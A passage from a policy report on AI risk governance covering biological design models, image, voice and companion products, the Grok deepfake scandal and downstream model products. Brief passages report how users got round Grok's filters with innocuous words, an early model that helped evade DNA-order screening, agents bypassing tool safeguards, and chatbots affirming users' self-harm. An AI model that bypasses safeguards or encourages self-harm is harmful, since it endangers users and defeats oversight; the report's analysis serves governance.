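How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on who would suffer if a developer broke it. Krueger notes that a developer facing an 80% risk of extinction has little reason to want to be first, so it might hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. But when a criminal misuses an open-weight model, other people usually bear the harm while the developer keeps the customers and publicity. Trust alone is less likely to work in that case. This supports Anthropic's view that third parties should ultimately oversee all relevant frontier developers, without creating unnecessary work for smaller developers.

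In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body, according to a report by The Information cited in 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*. An agreement could reduce the pressure the three put on one another, but it would not bind Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose open-weight releases can change the baseline for everyone.

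## Biology models

OpenAI's proposed thresholds are for highly capable general-purpose models. They don't cover most *biological AI models*, which developers train on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological material. Universities build most of these models, and very few have any documented safeguards.

### What the models do and who builds them

Biologists write DNA and proteins as strings of letters, so a model can learn from them much as a language model learns from text. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its university partners, learned by predicting the next letter in about 9 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can also write new DNA as long as the genome of a simple organism.

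Other models work with molecular shapes. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules attached to them. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, generates the shape of a new protein that should bind to a chosen target, and a second program then finds a sequence that folds into that shape. ESM3, from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together. Some models use a virus's genetic sequence to predict how transmissible or drug-resistant the virus is.

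Most of these models are small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Evo 2, one of the largest, has 40 billion. A university group can afford to train a small model, and universities produced the vast majority of those in the survey. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI considers notable.

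### Why chat safeguards don't fit

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon usually has to describe the task in words, and trained refusals and filters respond to those words. A user of RFdiffusion supplies the structure of a target and some settings. A drug company and an attacker could enter much the same inputs, with no sign of what either intends. A filter would have to detect a dangerous protein from its sequence or shape alone, which is much harder than spotting a written request for a weapon. Many people also run these models on their own computers, where they could remove a filter.

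Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research organisation RAND Europe, also argues that existing AI rules concentrate on moderating content and refusing harmful requests because they were designed for language models. Controls on computing hardware also suit biological tools poorly, since many of these tools need only modest computing power and open data.

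### How four developers handle the risk

| Model | Main precaution | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | No viruses that infect humans or other complex organisms in the training data | Weights, code and training data |
| ESM3 | No viral sequences or closely regulated pathogens and toxins in the open version's training data | Weights of the open version |
| AlphaFold 3 | The web server blocks predictions for certain viral proteins | The server; the weights, for approved academic users |
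| RFdiffusion | A voluntary statement by protein designers | Weights and code |

Arc gives the most evidence that its precaution had an effect. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers found that the finished model, Evo 2, did badly on viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants), and no better than chance on some tasks. They also tried and failed to make it generate dangerous viral proteins. Epoch AI lists Evo 2 as one of the few specialised models whose developers reported both a risk assessment and tests of dangerous abilities before release.

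*The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that the exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses, which vaccine researchers might also want. A developer can't easily remove the knowledge an attacker needs without losing some that virologists need.

Google DeepMind relied more on controlling access. It consulted more than 50 outside experts before launching AlphaFold 3 in 2024, and at first offered the model only through a web server. Later that year it released the code and let academic researchers apply to use the weights for non-commercial work. The block on the server doesn't apply to the copies that approved researchers run themselves. The non-commercial licence was at least partly a commercial decision, because Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to develop drugs.

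RFdiffusion has no comparable control. David Baker, whose laboratory led its development, signed a 2024 statement in which protein designers promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The promise is sensible, but people can download the model without signing the statement.

Some developers explain why they think a model needs no special protection. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses. Its developers judged it to be low risk because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans and only 1% infect any mammal. Most university groups offer less explanation than this, but the small share of such viruses in the data doesn't prove that the model is weak on them. Testing the model on those viruses, as Arc did with Evo 2, would be better evidence.

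### Does data exclusion last?

Studies of language models found that filtering the training data holds up fairly well against later harmful fine-tuning. There is less reason for confidence with biological models. Epoch AI warns that when a developer excludes data but publishes the weights, someone can recover the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on suitable data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, says in its issue brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that people may be able to partly recover such abilities, and that general-purpose AI agents could help them do so.

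Fine-tuning is also common in this field. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey (253 of 1,196) are fine-tuned versions of another model, and 58 of those build on ESM-2, a family of protein models. Arc Institute encourages this reuse. In *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Arc's chief technology officer, Dave Burke, compares Evo 2 to "an operating system kernel" on which others can build many applications.

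Exclusion is still worthwhile because it stops casual misuse of the published model, and reversing it takes data, some skill and a way to check that the result works. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes evaluating models before release and allowing for what they might gain from additional data, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 3.2% of the models it surveyed. Even that figure overstates the share for specialised developers, because the survey also includes leading general-purpose language models, which account for over half of the models with safeguards. The survey found safeguards in 95% of the language models but only 1.4% of the rest, which works out to about 17 specialised models.

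To find the models, Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers and found roughly 34,000 candidates. It used one language model to discard irrelevant papers and another to extract details from the rest. Researchers then reviewed the 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

This method probably misses some safeguards, because the manual check could remove false reports but wouldn't find precautions that the software missed or that a developer described only on its website. Epoch AI also has little information about models that drug companies use internally. It has removed the safeguard details from the public version of its database, so researchers with a legitimate interest have to ask for them. This makes its count harder to check, though a public list of unprotected models could help people who want to misuse them.

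The specialised models that have safeguards use different ones from the language models. About 35% filter their training data, and 65% apply safety techniques after the main training. Only 6% filter requests or outputs during use, compared with 95% of the language models that have safeguards. Epoch AI didn't assess whether any of these measures work.

A missing safeguard matters only if the model can do something dangerous. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more useful for judging that. It identifies 1,131 tools in eight categories, from vaccine design to the prediction of pathogens' properties, and assesses 57 of the most advanced more closely. It scores each of these for abilities relevant to misuse and for maturity and availability, then combines the scores.

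| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the red tools are open source, which means at least eight of the 13.

The researchers deliberately chose advanced tools, so their results don't show that nearly a quarter of all biological models are dangerous. Even in this group, about half needed no immediate action. The index therefore supports focusing on a small number of tools. Epoch AI's survey suggests that few of their developers will have taken precautions without being asked.

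Such a list goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor, still in development, that will assess new tools continually. It will include a calculator where developers can enter a model's features and release plans and get a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. This could help a university group with no biosecurity specialist. RAND says the result won't count as a safety certificate.

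### What a new model adds

Because so many biology models already exist, it makes sense to judge a new one by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models. Another program for designing proteins that bind to a target may add little risk if it does no better than RFdiffusion, while the first open model to predict accurately how a virus could evade immunity would add much more.

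Few developers could tell how much their own model adds to biological risk. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that the field lacks basic measurements of what specialised models can do and how quickly they are improving, although several biological risk tests exist for general-purpose models. According to Epoch AI, only 2.3% of the models it surveyed came with any risk-related evaluation, and about two-thirds of those were leading language models.

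A design also has to work in a laboratory. ScienceBlog describes an experiment in which researchers built and tested nearly 300 viruses that AI had designed to attack bacteria. Sixteen of them, about 5.6%, worked. An attacker without a laboratory or the skill to use one couldn't do this building and testing.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the best evidence on how far AI can replace such skill. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers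 turned off.

| Result | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with language models got further on average, with more of its members reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out a small negative effect or a large benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

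The trial tested language models, not biological design tools. It suggests that a lack of practical skill held novices back in mid-2025, and a tool that outputs a protein sequence wouldn't teach anyone to keep cells alive. But it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have that skill and are most likely to benefit from a better design. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between AI letting more people do what experts can already do and AI letting experts cause more harm than they could before. Design tools matter more for the danger from experts, while chatbots have received more attention for the other.

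The models have also improved since the trial. Participants struggled with one task partly because the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. The result is a reason to doubt that high benchmark scores translate directly into laboratory success, but it doesn't measure what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

### General-purpose models that design proteins

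The distinction between language models and design tools is also becoming less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, showed that the company's general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. GPT-5.5 had done badly on OpenAI's biological design tests earlier that year.

*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped to choose which designs to test. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their target, including at least one for each target. RFdiffusion's original paper reported a 19% success rate.

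The two percentages come from different experiments, so they give only a rough comparison. If they held for every target and each design succeeded or failed independently, a laboratory that wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would need to test *n* designs, where *p* is the success rate:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

That works out at 26 designs with GPT-6.2 and 15 with RFdiffusion. The specialised model is better, but a well-equipped laboratory could manage with either.

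In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 redesigned sequences for antibody-like proteins that already worked. About 70% of 182 new sequences for one type still bound to their targets, as did 66% of 272 for another. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion's 27.8%. A newer, unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7%, but nobody had tested those designs in a laboratory.

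General-purpose models can also operate the specialised tools. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview written instructions for running a protein-design project and let them work for 24 to 48 hours on each of 16 targets. The models chose where each protein should attach, installed open-source design programs and ranked their own results, with no human input into any design decision. Independent laboratories made the proteins and got interpretable measurements for 15 targets, and the models produced a working protein for 14 of those.

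An AI agent's help with biological tools could matter more for misuse than a better design program, because many of these tools are hard for non-specialists to install, run and interpret, and an agent can do much of that work. Agents could also weaken restrictions on the tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. If a developer keeps a model private but describes it fully in a paper, others may therefore be able to recreate it more easily than the developer expects.

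OpenAI has started to test whether a model can invent new methods for computational biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes the evaluation, EUREKA-Bench, which scores how accurate a method's predictions are and how original the method is.

### Oversight by type or by ability

GPT-6.2 received far more scrutiny than most specialised tools do. SecureBio had access to several versions for about three weeks before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the testing led OpenAI to fix a weakness in a backup safeguard before release.

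RFdiffusion is free to download and may be better than GPT-6.2 at designing binding proteins. A rule that applied only to general-purpose models would exclude RFdiffusion, and a rule that applied only to specialised biological models would exclude GPT-6.2, so it makes more sense to base oversight on what a model can do. GPT-6.2 would still need more testing than RFdiffusion, because it can also plan experiments, explain laboratory methods and run other tools.

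Under METR's template, developers with special biological training data go through fuller testing. But training data is only a warning sign, and a rule based on it would treat a harmless protein classifier much like a tool that predicts immune evasion. Short screening tests for each kind of ability would be fairer, if researchers can develop ones that a small university group could run.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and biological tools together, because the combination can do things that neither can do alone. It also cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards built into a biological tool won't be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. According to the forum, the joint approach to biosecurity that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs (2026) published in July makes better tests for agents a near-term priority. These companies develop both kinds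 of model, so they are in a good position to test the combination.

### Openness and managed access

Researchers have good reasons to publish their models. Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2's weights, code and data to speed up research. Other scientists can check the results or adapt the model to a disease its developers never considered. A laboratory can also run the model on its own computers, which keeps unpublished data in-house. Most of this work is unrelated to dangerous pathogens.

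*Managed access* would limit the riskiest tools to legitimate researchers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises a framework for this in *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*: assign each tool a risk level, offer different levels of access, and verify that users are legitimate. For example, anyone might download a low-risk protein model, while a tool that predicts immune evasion would go only to researchers whose institution confirms who they are and what they are working on.

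OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its line of models for the life sciences. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a preview limited to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security. In September 2026 the company opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. When it updated the model in October, it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which has sections on biological tests and access controls.

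A university group would find this harder because someone has to check applications, host the model and deal with people who share their access. Developers of the tools in the RAND index work in 76 countries, and a strict system could exclude good researchers at little-known institutions, including some in places with the greatest need for new vaccines. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's survey are available solely through an API, so most developers would have to change how they release their models.

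These costs are a strong argument against restricting all biological models, but a weaker one against restricting a dozen or so. A funder or government could pay for a shared service to vet users of the riskiest tools, and the rest could stay open. It is too late to restrict the open-source tools already rated red.

Managed access also does little to prevent accidents. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, GovAI expects AI to bring more people into advanced biological work, including hobbyists and people in poorly equipped laboratories who intend no harm. A user can pass every identity check and still mishandle a dangerous organism, so GovAI recommends stronger laboratory safety alongside measures against misuse.

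Screening orders for synthetic DNA can catch dangerous designs from an old open-source tool as well as from GPT-6.2, because it happens when someone tries to turn a sequence into physical material. The Frontier Model Forum reports that even upgraded screening software detects only some of the dangerous sequences that AI has rewritten or that someone has split into pieces. Still, it is much easier for a few suppliers to update their software than for a thousand research groups to recall their models.

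## Image, voice and companion products

The main harms from image, voice and companion products are sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, impersonation, emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. Making a fake nude of a classmate takes only a photo and a sentence of instructions, whereas an attacker with a dangerous biological design still needs a laboratory. None of these harms requires a very capable model. People were growing attached to Replika, a companion app launched in 2017, when chatbots could still do very little.

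Tests for weapons or hacking ability therefore miss these harms. A model that fails every virology question could still copy someone's face well enough to humiliate them. Safety frameworks often miss these harms too, because they focus on catastrophes. xAI's definition of catastrophic misuse, for example, covers only weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, so it excludes sexual images, however many are made. The danger depends more on how a product works: whose photos people can edit, who sees the results, and whether children get the same service as adults.

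### Image and video generators

Some specialised image and video developers describe their precautions in reasonable detail. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, published a transparency report covering April 2024 to April 2025. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes the practices of Runway, which makes video generators. Black Forest Labs, the German developer of the FLUX image models, described its precautions in the 2025 model card for FLUX.1 Kontext.

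| Practice | Stability AI | Runway | Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filters out sexual content and checked part of the data against lists of known child abuse images | Screens out sexual content involving children or adults | Filters out sexual content and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known child abuse images |
| Testing before release | Staff and outside experts try to produce prohibited images | Tests text, images, video and audio as far as the law permits | Internal and outside tests |
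| Provenance marks | On output from its API, but not from its open models | On generated content | On output from its API |
| Weights | Open for many models | Hosted service for its video models | Open for some models |

The provenance marks follow the C2PA standard, which attaches to each file a signed record of how the image was made. This helps honest users and news organisations, but taking a screenshot removes the record. Google DeepMind also puts an invisible watermark in the image itself, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with strong watermark protection. Stability AI tried other kinds of watermark and found that they reduced image quality.

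Midjourney keeps its weights private, and its community guidelines prohibit nudity and sexual images. Outsiders can't learn from these guidelines how the company filters its data or tests its models.

Testing whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material is unusually difficult because making it is a crime, even for a tester. Stability AI therefore asks its models for adult nudity and sexual activity, and treats any such output as a warning sign. This is a sensible substitute, since a model that can't generate adult nudity is less likely to generate sexual images of children. Stability AI says it tested all its models this way and found no related problems. A British police unit also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before release and could not produce any abuse material.

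Filters for adult content are a weaker way of cleaning the training data. *Safety by Design*, from Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, warns that they can miss abuse images, including amateurish ones. Thorn (2026) notes that LAION-5B and NudeNet, two public datasets used to train image generators, contained thousands of abuse images. Stability AI found none when it checked against lists of known abuse images, but it checked only a subset of its data, and those lists can't identify new material.

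Both companies also report suspected child abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Stability AI sent 13 reports in its twelve-month period, and Runway sent 516 in 2025. Runway may have more users uploading files or be better at detecting abuse, so the difference doesn't mean that it is more dangerous.

The biggest difference among these companies is whether they publish their models' weights. Stability AI's API checks prompts, uploads and finished images, but someone running Stable Diffusion on their own hardware can skip them all. So for open releases, the company's most important precaution is clean training data.

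The frontier labs have made similar promises about child abuse material. Thorn (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alongside Stability AI, Meta and Mistral among the companies that pledged to follow its child-safety principles. Mistral made this pledge although it had no published safety framework, which suggests that a company can take child abuse material seriously while doing little about weapons.

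### The Grok scandal

xAI is a much larger developer than any of these image companies, and it failed badly at preventing the same harm. The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The main events were:

- *July 2025.* xAI introduced Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a real person's face recognisable in an edited picture.
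- *23–24 December 2025.* An "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures on X, the social network owned by the same group, including pictures that other people had posted.
- *28 December.* xAI and X began investigating after learning that people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children.
- *8 January 2026.* xAI blocked such requests to @Grok, an account that posts its answers publicly on X, and limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers.
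- *14 January.* xAI extended the block on sexual images to the other versions of Grok.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including 23,000 of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) estimated a more conservative 1.8 million, counting only images of women.

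The estimate of 23,000 is based on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. Judging age from a picture adds uncertainty, and not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material. But even a much lower number would be terrible for a period of 11 days.

xAI did have safeguards. Its filters looked for words such as "child", but users got around the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". More surprisingly, the company had anticipated the general problem. Its privacy assessment mentioned that people might use realistic images for sexual exploitation and blackmail, but rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk. xAI didn't assess @Grok separately because it saw the account as just another way to reach existing features. However, @Grok put the results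 in a public thread, often in front of the victim and everyone who followed the conversation. Testing the model alone could not have revealed that danger.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports under European law, and that in one of them it called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

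xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" and says it acted promptly. xAI and X told the Canadian commissioner that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate, but the commissioner rejected this because the companies built the tool, host it and offer it commercially. The commissioner's reasoning is fair, especially since xAI later showed it could do more. The non-profit AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of the images it sampled from the last week of December, but in only about 10% by mid-January. Some users may have lost interest, but the new restrictions probably explain much of the fall, and xAI could have introduced them before adding the button.

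X told the commissioner that its changes had roughly halved Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations", but did not give the total. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform.

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. The table of other official responses draws on the Canadian findings, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), Golunova's *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026), PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*, and Rankin's *States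 sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (2026).

| Authority | Action | Result or possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 and narrowed it to illegal content on 14 October | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Opened an investigation on 15 January | Found on 11 June that both companies had broken privacy law |
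| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X on 26 January | Still a live case in early December |
| Ireland's data protection regulator | Opened an investigation of X in early 2026 | Possible fine under EU privacy law |
| Amsterdam District Court | Banned Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their explicit consent on 26 March | €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €10 million |
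| Virginia and Oregon | Sued on 23 November | Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation |

These cases have moved slowly compared with the harm. Canada's privacy commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could prove that their safeguards worked, and they refused. According to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, the commissioner can't issue orders or fines and would have to go to court. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case, which left Ofcom to investigate X (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

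The Dutch court acted fastest on whether the companies' safeguards worked. The companies described their measures, but Offlimits, a Dutch centre against online abuse, produced screenshots showing that users could still get sexualised images of real people. The judges ruled that the companies had failed to show that their measures were effective. This is a better standard than counting safeguards, because a company can have many filters and still fail to block these images.

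### Voice cloning

Voice-cloning tools imitate a person's voice from a recording, and scammers have used them to pose as relatives in distress. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports tested six of them by trying to copy an employee's voice from existing audio. It concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The details come from IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) and NBC News' *AI can steal your voice*.

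| Product | How it checked consent | How well the check worked |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | The user ticked a box or made a similar declaration | It did not stop anyone willing to lie |
| Resemble AI | The user had to record the voice live | Testers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | The speaker had to read out a consent statement | Hard to fake without a clone from another service |

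Only Descript had a meaningful barrier, but a scammer could pass its check by cloning the voice with a competitor's product and having the clone read Descript's statement. Price was not much of an obstacle either, since ElevenLabs charged $5, Resemble AI charged $1 and the other four were free.

The test is almost two years old, so any of these companies may have improved its checks. Such checks have also become easier to avoid since May 2025, when Resemble AI published Chatterbox, an open-weight model that can clone a voice from a short sample. Someone who runs a private copy can do so without any company checking for consent, and can remove the step that adds an inaudible watermark.

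OpenAI was more cautious with its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine. In March 2024 it said the model needed only a 15-second sample, and it put off a wide release because of the potential for misuse. It limited access to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's explicit consent. Holding back was easier for OpenAI than it would be for ElevenLabs, since OpenAI earns most of its money from other products. But Descript's consent statement shows that a company can sell voice cloning and still make impersonation harder.

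### Companion chatbots

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, became popular with teenagers. It accepted Americans from the age of 13 and relied on them to give their real age. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of its characters. His mother sued that October, and other families followed. The company announced a series of changes:

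1. In October 2024 it added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention line when they write about self-harm.
2. In December 2024 it announced a more restricted model for under-18s and a reminder after an hour of use.
3. In March 2025 it began offering parents a summary of their child's activity.
4. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with characters. It introduced software that estimates users' ages, backed by an outside identity-checking service.

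The last change was by far the biggest, because it removed the product's main feature for a whole group of customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025, seven weeks before Character.AI announced the ban. It ordered Character.AI, Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from keeping users engaged. The inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse any of them of breaking the law, but Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators as one of its reasons for the ban. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant with close ties to the company, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits.

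Replika's maker, Luka, was not among the companies that received an FTC order. Luka says the app is only for adults, but in 2023 Italy's data protection authority found that the app had no age check and didn't block users who said they were children. The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and said the age checks Luka had since added were still inadequate. Luka warns users that Replika can't help in a crisis and tells them to seek professional help, but someone who depends on the app may still turn to it first.

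Replika also shows why dependence is hard to treat once it has developed. When Luka removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users said they felt they had lost a partner, and the company soon restored it for existing customers. Because a sudden safety measure can hurt the people it is meant to protect, it is better to limit dependence early.

Independent testing from before Character.AI's ban supports keeping children off these products. In April 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, published tests it had run with Stanford researchers on the companion apps Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. Testers posing as teenagers easily got sexual conversations and dangerous advice. Common Sense Media recommended that nobody under 18 use such companions. The tests don't show how well Character.AI's newer age checks work, and a determined teenager may still get past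 them.

The frontier labs are not clearly better at preventing this harm. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. One of the first came in August 2025 from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked about suicide with ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. It introduced parental controls the following month and later began estimating users' ages, but it still lets teenagers have open-ended conversations, so Character.AI's rule is now stricter. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults.

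OpenAI's main advantage is in measuring the problem. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI's estimates don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped. But a companion company has even more reason to measure these signs, and could use the same method on its own conversations.

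### Why some products are less careful

Specialisation doesn't explain these differences well. Runway and Stability AI each make a narrow range of products and take more visible care over sexual images than xAI did. Developers that are good at testing their models for weapons risks aren't necessarily as careful elsewhere. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C from the Future of Life Institute for current harms, only slightly above the C- for Z.ai and Alibaba, which both failed on risk assessment. The current harms grades also cover matters such as privacy and military use, so they are only a rough guide.

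The user base matters more, because a companion app full of teenagers needs stronger protections than a video tool for film-makers, and a mistake on a huge social network harms more people. But the user base explains less well why a safeguard is weak than how much damage the weakness can do, since xAI knew that X had an enormous audience and Character.AI knew that teenagers used its service.

The business model is the best explanation for the weak safeguards on these products. Voice-cloning companies want new customers to get a result within minutes, and a proper consent check slows that down. A companion app benefits when people keep talking, even if talking less would be better for them. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that xAI removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users to a lagging product. It also alleges that limiting image generation to subscribers "simply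 made that generation profitable". xAI denies that it intended to produce the images at issue. But it had advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, so permissiveness was part of what it sold.

A company whose business model discourages caution can still adopt safeguards. Descript sold voice cloning with a better check than its rivals used. Character.AI stopped offering its core product to minors, but only after lawsuits and questions from regulators, which suggests that outside pressure can lead a company to accept lost business for the sake of safety. That pressure is weaker on a developer that publishes its weights, because the people who misuse its model may never be its customers.

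## Products built on another developer's model

Many companies that sell an AI product didn't train the model inside it from scratch. Some pay a frontier lab for access to a hosted model. Others download an open-weight model, train it further for one kind of work and sell the result under their own name. Several companies then share responsibility for one product, and each might assume that another has done the safety testing.

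### Who can do what

The chain has up to four links, though one company often fills more than one of them.

| Link | What it can test | Safeguards it can add | Misuse it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | The original model, including copies it has retrained for harm | Filtered training data, trained refusals | None on other companies' computers |
| Company that trains the model further | The model before and after the extra training | New refusal training | None, unless it also hosts the model or sells the product |
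| Host, which runs the model on its servers | The model it receives | Filters on requests and answers | The requests, though often not who sent them |
| Product seller | The whole product, with its tools and instructions | Limits on tools, permission checks, closing accounts | What its users do |

The base-model developer usually knows more about the model, while the seller knows more about how people use it. Tse and colleagues point out that when many products share a few open base models, an unresolved flaw can cause related failures in all of those products.

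Cognition's SWE-1.5, a coding model from October 2025, involved at least three companies. Cognition started from an open-source model that it didn't name at launch, trained it further, had the chip company Cerebras run it, and sold it through its own programming tool, Windsurf. A customer who wanted to look up the base model's safety tests wouldn't have known which model to look for.

### Cursor's Composer models

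In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software with little supervision. The launch materials presented it as Cursor's own and didn't mention an outside base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Users noticed a model name that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and one asked about it in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it was "a miss" to leave Kimi out. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had permission to use Kimi through a commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

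Cursor has been open about the base model since then. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and explains how Cursor trained it further, first on a large amount of code and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well. The next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. But the company hasn't disclosed the data it used for the extra training, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes.

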